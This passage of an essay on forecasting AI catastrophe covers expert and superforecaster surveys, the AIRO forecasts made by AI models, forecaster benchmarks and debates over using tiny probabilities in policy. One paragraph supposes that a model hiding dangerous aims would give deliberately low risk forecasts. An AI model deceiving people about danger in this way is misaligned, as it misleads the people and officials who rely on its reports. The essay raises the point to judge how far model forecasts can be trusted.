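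Another of Hanania's readers noted that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI. Using those estimates to argue against regulation would then be circular. Many panellists in Wave 9 seem to expect restrictions. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block or limit an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count towards the forecast question because Anthropic had already released both models.

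## Forecasts of catastrophe made by AI models

On 11 September 2026, three months after LEAP's panel answered its questions about catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which AI models answer similar questions every week. Surveying people this often would be impractical. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

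### How the models forecast

FRI picks the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard AI tests into one number. It takes at most one model from each model family. At launch, the four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model chooses its own web searches, reads the pages it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and a list of key sources. The institute publishes the individual forecasts and their unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two.

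The main questions use FRI's usual 10% threshold for a catastrophe. One covers catastrophes from any cause, and another covers only those in which AI is the proximate cause. The models also forecast whether AI will enable the disempowerment of humanity, and how much harm will come from AI-related incidents such as cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics and misaligned behaviour. The deadlines range from six months away to 2100.

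The questions about incidents have several thresholds, and deaths, illness and economic damage can all count towards them. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million of damage. A high forecast for that threshold could therefore mean that the models are forecasting expensive hacking and few deaths. The *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford sees an advantage in including smaller losses, because people can observe them and they may be informative about larger ones.

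### The first results

These are the medians from the run of 10 September, next to those of LEAP's experts.

| Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| AI catastrophe, experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, experts | – | 4.2% | 10% |

The models' forecast probability of a catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 is about three times the experts'. The two groups' forecasts for other causes by 2050 are close, at 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, calculated by subtracting the AI figure from the total.

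The models' forecasts also differ. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5%, slightly below the experts, and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The middle two forecasts average 6% and neither is above 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5%. Replacing one or two models could therefore change the headline figure a lot, even without any new events in the world.

On 23 September, Harford reported that the models' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 had fallen below 5%, while their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5%. If both numbers come from the same run, their estimate of the risk from other causes had risen by at least a percentage point in two weeks. Random variation between runs seems a likelier explanation than news about asteroids or nuclear weapons.

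### Do the numbers fit together?

Forecasts can be checked for consistency even when they can't be checked against events. AIRO's medians pass the simplest tests. The risk from AI is never higher than the risk from all causes, and no forecast falls when the deadline moves later. Some XPT participants made the mistake of giving a lower probability for a later deadline.

Dividing the forecasts into periods is a harder test. The table shows the approximate annual risk implied by the medians, with "other causes" again calculated by subtraction.

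| Period | AI | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Then to the end of 2030 | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.28% | 0.09% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.13% | 0.08% |

The pattern for AI is plausible, since the forecasts may reflect much more dangerous systems after 2027. But there is no obvious reason for the other dangers to become six times as likely after one year and then half as likely after 2030. The most likely explanation is that the models' answers for different deadlines are inconsistent, in which case either the 12-month figure is too low or the 2030 figure is too high. However, some of the other dangers may involve AI indirectly, such as a war that begins over AI, and subtracting medians gives only approximate figures.

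AIRO also examines how the risk depends on AI progress over the next six months. The models' median forecast for the top score on the Epoch index on 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise an estimate of 0.47% to about 0.67%.

The same models' risk estimates for slower progress have an upper limit if each model's estimate always increases with the score. The average risk across the top quarter of possible scores must then be at least 1.42 times the overall average, so the average across the other three-quarters can be at most (1 − 0.25 × 1.42)/0.75, or 0.86, times the overall average. For scores below the median, the risk by 2030 should be about 0.40% or less.

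LEAP's experts more than tripled their 2030 estimate when they assumed rapid progress up to that year. Six months of slightly faster progress should change a forecast by less.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

FRI takes these forecasts seriously mainly because AI models do well on ForecastBench, FRI's continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset" questions, which FRI generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics. The rest are "market" questions from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and forecasters see the platform's probability from ten days before their deadline.

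In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. They also mentioned a podcast in which Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

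Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41 in a test of equal accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. These values mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it. FRI acknowledged that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

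Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. The superforecasters made theirs in July 2024, largely alone and with little updating, so FRI has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions in 2026. Good Judgment also thought many of the questions were too easy to answer from data. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the dispute, but FRI concedes that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round with superforecasters.

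One of Good Judgment's complaints is that the models may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used 423,396 forecasts on questions with known answers to measure how much information forecasters add to those prices. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price they had been given. None was significantly more accurate after correction for multiple tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

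FRI also runs some of its own models with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the typical run scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. This suggests that a good part of AI's success on market questions came from human forecasts. However, the comparison understates what AIRO's models can do, because FRI's models had no search tools, and the superforecasters used the prices too.

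Contests in which people and AI models forecast at the same time avoid the problem of an old human baseline. Metaculus pits a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots. In 2024 and the first half of 2025, the bots lost by 9 to 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they lost by only 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, and that the summer difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). Good Judgment's remark in July that the professionals had led every such contest "by a large margin" no longer holds. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

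Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies compares such results to exhibition matches but accepts that the best agents are now close to skilled humans.

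That forecaster thinks the main advantage of AI agents is speed. In half an hour, an agent can do research that would take him a week, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. This is useful for Ethiopian elections, whose results one agent read in Amharic, but much less useful for an AI catastrophe, which has no historical frequency.

These systems may also forecast AI progress worse than they forecast other subjects. Alexander says that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, which he counts among their failures. Some experts he spoke to doubted that the pattern was real. If it is, AIRO's forecast of the top Epoch score in March 2027 is probably too low, and its risk estimates could be too low.

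### Conditional questions

AI models that score well on plain questions may still answer conditional ones poorly. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 account, FRI tested this and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions, which they seemed not to fully understand.

The researchers Alexander spoke to expected the weakness to shrink gradually as models improve. They wouldn't guess whether current models were better or worse than an average intelligent person at conditional forecasting, but they thought top superforecasters were still ahead. FRI is working on a benchmark that should allow a better comparison within months.

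Until then, AIRO's factor of 1.42 and FRI's preliminary forecasts for different AI policies deserve less trust than AIRO's plain forecasts. The policy forecasts could also make a useful policy look harmful, as in the earlier example of the safety law.

### Giving a model sub-questions

Language models should be good subjects for testing decomposition because a researcher can ask them the same question many times and erase their memory of earlier attempts, which is impossible with people. The best system on ForecastBench, made by Cassi, splits questions into sub-questions and generates search queries, then collects and filters recent information. Several models make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

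Cassi's high rank doesn't show that the sub-questions help. The system also has better information than a plain model and averages several forecasts, and either could account for its accuracy. If the sub-questions do help, it may be mainly by suggesting what to search for, which is quite different from estimating the probability of each part and multiplying the results.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows how an AI forecaster can fall into the pattern that worried Yudkowsky. Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. After five minutes it answered 7% and described a "tough conjunctive chain" of four difficulties: more than 200 viruses cause colds, the project to stop them has a tight schedule, people may not bother with nasal sprays, and nobody measures colds well enough to confirm the result.

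The system gave no probability for any of the four steps. Assigning each a 50% chance gives about 6%, so its answer is close to what someone could reach for any four-step chain without considering the subject. The answer may still be right, since colds are hard to prevent. But the explanation also calls the goal very ambitious "without transformative AI acceleration", and 2040 is 14 years away. AI could speed up research by then, and the four-step chain may omit that route.

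A controlled test would give one model the same questions and search results under three conditions. In the first, the model would answer directly. In the second, it would estimate sub-questions and combine the estimates. In the third, it would reason for as long as in the second but without decomposing the question. The third condition would test the objection to niplav's review that decomposition may help only by making forecasters think longer.

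Such a test would be far cheaper than the one niplav proposed for people. If the Brier scores from two conditions typically differ by 0.1 on the same question, 500 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of about 0.013. The questions should be about events that haven't happened yet, because known answers can leak into what a model reads. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on several claims that models match top forecasters because the tests behind them used questions with known answers.

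### Borrowed estimates and shared errors

The concern that models may copy existing forecasts is more serious for AIRO than for ForecastBench. The market prices a model could copy on ForecastBench have a good record. AIRO's models can get many published estimates of AI catastrophe from their training data or a web search, but nobody knows whether any of those estimates is accurate.

The models' forecasts are very close to those of the XPT's experts. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, while the models put it at 0.47%, 6% and 12.3%. For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts gave 20% and the models 19%. The models could have reached these numbers independently, but the match is so close that they more likely borrowed from the XPT's well-known results. If so, AIRO partly repeats a 2022 tournament in which many of the experts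 had ties to effective altruism.

FRI could test now whether the models' forecasts depend on human risk estimates. The models already list their key sources, so researchers could count how often such estimates appear among them. They could also block pages that contain these estimates, including AIRO's dashboard, and see how much the forecasts change. Blocking pages wouldn't remove what the models learned in training, but a large change would show that the models had been using estimates from their searches as well as facts.

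Taking the median of four models removes little error if all four make the same mistakes. Averaging four forecasts halves the typical error if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only 8% if the errors of each pair have a correlation of 0.8. AIRO's models come from two companies, and all four have probably learned from much of the same text. Adding weaker models would not obviously help either. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, far more than the ten best bots did.

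The models are also estimating the danger of systems like themselves. Training could lower their estimates, because the companies that train them also sell them and want them to look safe, or raise them, because much of the writing about AI catastrophe comes from people who fear it. The first results don't favour either explanation, since Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest estimate for 2050 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest.

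A model that was hiding dangerous aims would have a reason to forecast a low probability of catastrophe. A low forecast from a model is therefore less reassuring than the same forecast from a person with an equally good record, because models would give low forecasts both if AI were safe and if it were dangerous and deceptive. AIRO's questions about misalignment incidents offer a partial check. The scores would show within a few years if a model forecast epidemics and ordinary cybercrime accurately but regularly underestimated harm done by AI systems.

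## Whether long-run forecasts of rare events can be trusted

The outcome will provide little evidence of whether a low probability of extinction was right, whether a person or an AI model made the forecast. Survival until 2100 would favour the XPT superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by a factor of only about 1.03 (99.62% divided by 97%). Someone who found the two forecasts equally credible in 2022 should then be 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

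An observer would have to see humanity survive about 110 independent dangers, each with the same pair of forecasts, to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the experts. Extinction would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of nearly eight, but no one would survive to use that evidence.

Forecasts of catastrophe are slightly easier to judge than forecasts of extinction. A century without an AI catastrophe would favour the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% over the experts' 12% by a factor of 1.11. A catastrophe would favour the experts' estimate by a factor of 5.6, and some people would survive to see the result. For the forecasts for 2030, the absence of a catastrophe would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.003. Researchers therefore have to look for indirect evidence, such as how well people have forecast other distant events and whether they can give stable answers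 about very unlikely ones.

### Forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence on long horizons comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts that Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, as a sideline to his larger study of political experts. Forecasters estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would test and openly declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether secession, war or negotiation would change borders in 40 cases. Fifteen of the forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in border disputes, and the rest were well-educated generalists. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

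The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every case a probability of change equal to the frequency with which change actually occurred, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Question | No change | Actual frequency | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
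| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists tied with the rules at five years but beat them easily at 10 and 25. For the 25-year deadline, they gave an average probability of 72% to cases where a country acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to cases where it didn't, while the non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, both groups beat the rules at every deadline, but the specialists did no better than the non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that expertise helped on nuclear weapons but not on borders because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than anyone understands what makes a country break up.

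So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, but the nuclear result depends on just three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and deadline as separate cases, although anyone who was right about Pakistan over 10 years was probably right over 25. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Older predictions are unlikely to add much because, as Open Philanthropy notes, many were too imprecise to score or concerned things that nobody reliably measures any more.

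When Tetlock and colleagues projected the trend out to 100 years, the nuclear specialists still beat a forecaster who always says 50%. That is a low bar for rare events, since always saying 0% would have easily beaten the 50% forecaster over the 25 years the researchers observed.

The study's answer scale is a bigger problem for applying its results to AI extinction. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and the instructions told them to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. A forecaster who believed the chance was 0.38% and one who believed it was 3% would both have answered zero, as about 65% of the answers did. The study shows that some people could tell which countries were likely to build a bomb, but not that anyone can distinguish a 3% risk from a 0.38% one.

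The 1997 survey also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which hadn't happened for half a century. The nuclear specialists gave it a 5% chance within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the other forecasters gave 13% and 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, but 25 years without one is only 1.09 times as likely under their 11% forecast as under the others' 18%. If an attack had occurred before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the other forecasters. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave nearly the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had scored better would barely change an estimate of the risk over the century.

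### Probabilities below 1%

People's estimates of very small probabilities can be unstable, as FRI's survey of the public, which accompanied the XPT, shows. When FRI asked 912 college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming the American president (1 in 10 million). They then answered in the form "1 in X", and the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

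With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

FRI changed both the format and the examples, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. People usually see long odds quoted for lotteries and percentages for elections or the weather, so the format may influence how high a probability they give. Alternatively, someone who has just read the odds of dying from lightning may decide that extinction is even less likely. FRI could separate the two effects by showing some people the same examples as percentages and others the "1 in X" format with only everyday examples.

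The lower answer isn't necessarily more accurate. Many respondents may have thought extinction through AI was possible but very unlikely, had no number in mind, and chosen one that seemed small on the scale they were given. The effect is probably weaker among the XPT's participants, but even a much smaller effect would matter. A change of wording that lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of 100 would take it from 0.38% to about 0.004%, a shift more than ten times as large as the eightfold gap between the groups.

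Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people tend to ignore very small probabilities until someone asks about them, and then give them too much weight. A reader commented on the post that forecasters may also be picturing the wrong event. Killing 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, 160 times the XPT's threshold for extinction. Someone who imagines a disaster on that scale and calls it extinction will overestimate the probability of extinction.

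FRI planned to test other ways of asking, such as having forecasters say whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, like being struck by lightning. The public survey suggests that the choice of comparison could influence the answer, so researchers would need to check that different comparisons lead to the same number. FRI also planned to have people forecast events in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. Ezra Karger later said in 80,000 Hours' interview highlights, *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events.

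Tetlock and colleagues recommend a method that avoids asking for a tiny probability directly. Forecasters first estimate the chance that an event will ever happen. Then, assuming it will, they give the dates by which it is 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. Someone might give a 10% chance that AI will ever cause extinction and a 5% chance that, if it does, it will do so before 2100. Multiplying these gives 0.5%. Both parts are easier to think about than 0.5%, but an error in either carries over in full to the result.

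Some evidence suggests that small probabilities from skilled forecasters are informative. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, says that precise numbers improved geopolitical forecasts most when the probabilities were very small. But he illustrates why precision matters with the difference between 5% and 2%, and both are well above the superforecasters' figure for extinction.

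### The case against using the numbers in policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argued this in a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and republished it in October 2026, saying that the latest estimates were no more rigorous. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable model, or a good forecasting record. They think none of these can justify a probability of extinction from AI.

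Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor look at the comparisons people have proposed for AI, such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. They argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

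Scientists can model the risk from asteroids. They can extrapolate how often large impacts occur from thousands of observed small ones, and use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Models such as Cotra's estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these estimates far less certain than the asteroid calculation, and the models don't address loss of control.

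The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nobody would believe in an alien landing because someone good at calling elections had predicted it. They also argue that a forecaster can have a good record while greatly exaggerating rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never reports a probability below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the more accurate one to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that this kind of exaggeration is "empirically undetectable".

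That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large because the forecasters answer different questions, almost none of them about rare events. If both answered the same questions, and every event had a true probability below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough with either score. A scorer could also test one forecaster alone. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the 1% is probably too high, since a true 1% would produce that result only 5% of the time. Researchers could collect that many questions about rare events, but they would still have to assume that accuracy on topics such as coups and earthquakes carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about aliens is therefore the better objection.

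They also suspect that scoring encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% about something that then happens gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score. Someone who is unsure should therefore choose the upper part of their range. But a high estimate needn't be biased. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. Her overall probability is the average, 3.4%, so she should report and act on that number, even though two of her three possibilities are far lower.

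Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a stranger's guess doesn't provide one. For example, if officials ban companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the people who lose out can reasonably ask why. Karger partly agrees, saying that policymakers find it hard to rely on a number from a "black box" and much easier to rely on analysts who explain the mechanisms behind a decision.

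### Deciding without a reliable number

But officials rely on probabilities even when they refuse to state them. Karger points out that people in recent debates about AI policy have assumed the danger is large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. A government that does nothing because the danger seems remote is also making an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor make one too when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts in this area are so unreliable. In their essay, they say that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable way to decide who has to make the argument, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

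The precision a government needs depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. At the experts' 3%, it would save 24 million lives in expectation, at about $400 each. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would save 3 million, at about $3,300 each. Governments often pay millions of dollars to prevent one death, so the measure is a bargain on either estimate. At 1 in 30 million, it would save about 27 lives at nearly $400 million each, and would be a poor use of money. The disagreement between the two groups therefore hardly matters for this decision, but the instability of very small numbers could change it.

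The example assumes that someone knows the measure would reduce the risk by a tenth, but that reduction is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Another reader of the essay noted that scientists can say what an asteroid would do if nobody tried to deflect it, but that AI has no such baseline. Companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that do what they're told, so it is unclear what a forecast of AI risk already assumes about safety work. FRI has proposed asking for the risk under particular policies, but people's answers could still confuse correlation with cause, as in the earlier example of the safety law.

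Stating forecasts as numbers also shows where people disagree. Karger compares forecasts of existential risk to surveys of professional economists, who have regularly forecast inflation and growth since the 1960s, so that anyone can see how expectations change. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people interpret the same number very differently. They cite Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They would call people optimists only if their number was about a thousand times lower. But this example supports using numbers more than it counts against them, because the word "optimist" alone would not have shown how worried Khan was.

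Harford worries instead that even a correct number can distract people from more useful questions. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't consider whether customers would want mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a single probability of extinction leaves out how the disaster would happen, which officials need to know to prevent it.

Researchers can at least score forecasts of milder harm, such as LEAP's question about AI-driven events that kill 50 people. Scientists use small asteroids to estimate the risk from large ones, but using milder AI harms to estimate the risk of extinction is much harder. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal argues that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.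 Large and small asteroids obey the same physics, but a much more capable AI system might behave differently from earlier ones.

Milder harms are more useful for testing forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the XPT's 2030 questions to see whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on long-term risk. Results from Tetlock and colleagues give some reason to try this, since the specialists who forecast nuclear weapons developments most accurately five years ahead were still the most accurate 25 years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence of how well someone will forecast later milestones, though not extinction.

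### Which group deserves more weight

Narayanan and Kapoor say that if governments must use one group's numbers, they should use the superforecasters'. They cite research in which trained forecasters did better than subject experts. The 25-year study compared specialists with educated generalists who had no proven forecasting skill, so it doesn't contradict that research. But it suggests that knowledge helps with forecasting distant events when researchers understand what causes them, as they do with nuclear weapons, and may not help otherwise.

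A forecast of extinction through AI depends on how capable AI will become and whether very capable systems would kill everyone. The first question is partly technical, and the XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters on the four AI outcomes that FRI examined. The second is closer to the question of why countries break up, since no established theory covers it. The two sides in FRI's debates differed much more about the second question, so the experts have shown an advantage on the question that explains less of the disagreement.

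The experts may also be unrepresentative. Many of the XPT's experts had ties to effective altruism, and Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often go into AI research because they believe AI will transform the world, then spend their careers among others who think so. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters of a similar bias, since the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. This argument is less convincing for the XPT's superforecasters, because few of them had such ties.

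Specialists don't always exaggerate the danger they study. Tetlock and colleagues had expected nuclear specialists to exaggerate, but when the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. The specialists also gave lower chances of nuclear war over the next 25 years than the non-specialists did. However, people can make a career of studying nuclear weapons without believing that nuclear war is likely, and this is less true of people who study extinction through AI.

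The superforecasters' main strength is their record, which they earned by paying close attention to how often things have happened before. This method works well as long as the future resembles the past. It also leads to good scores on disaster questions in any period without a disaster, as it did for the people who gave low chances of nuclear war in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues wonder whether the best short-range forecasters are so well adapted to ordinary events that they would miss an extreme one. The superforecasters' record can't be used to settle this, and within the XPT, people's short-run accuracy had no clear relation to their estimates of risk.

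Karger says the superforecasters may not know enough about the subject, and that the experts may be biased towards overestimating the risk.

Someone who can't choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% can average the two, weighted by how much she trusts each group. Equal weights give 1.7%. Weights of 90% for the superforecasters and 10% for the experts give 0.64%, and nearly half of that comes from the experts' forecast, so she would have to be almost certain the experts were wrong before she could ignore them. The average always falls between the two forecasts, but the true risk could lie outside that range if both groups have made the same mistake.
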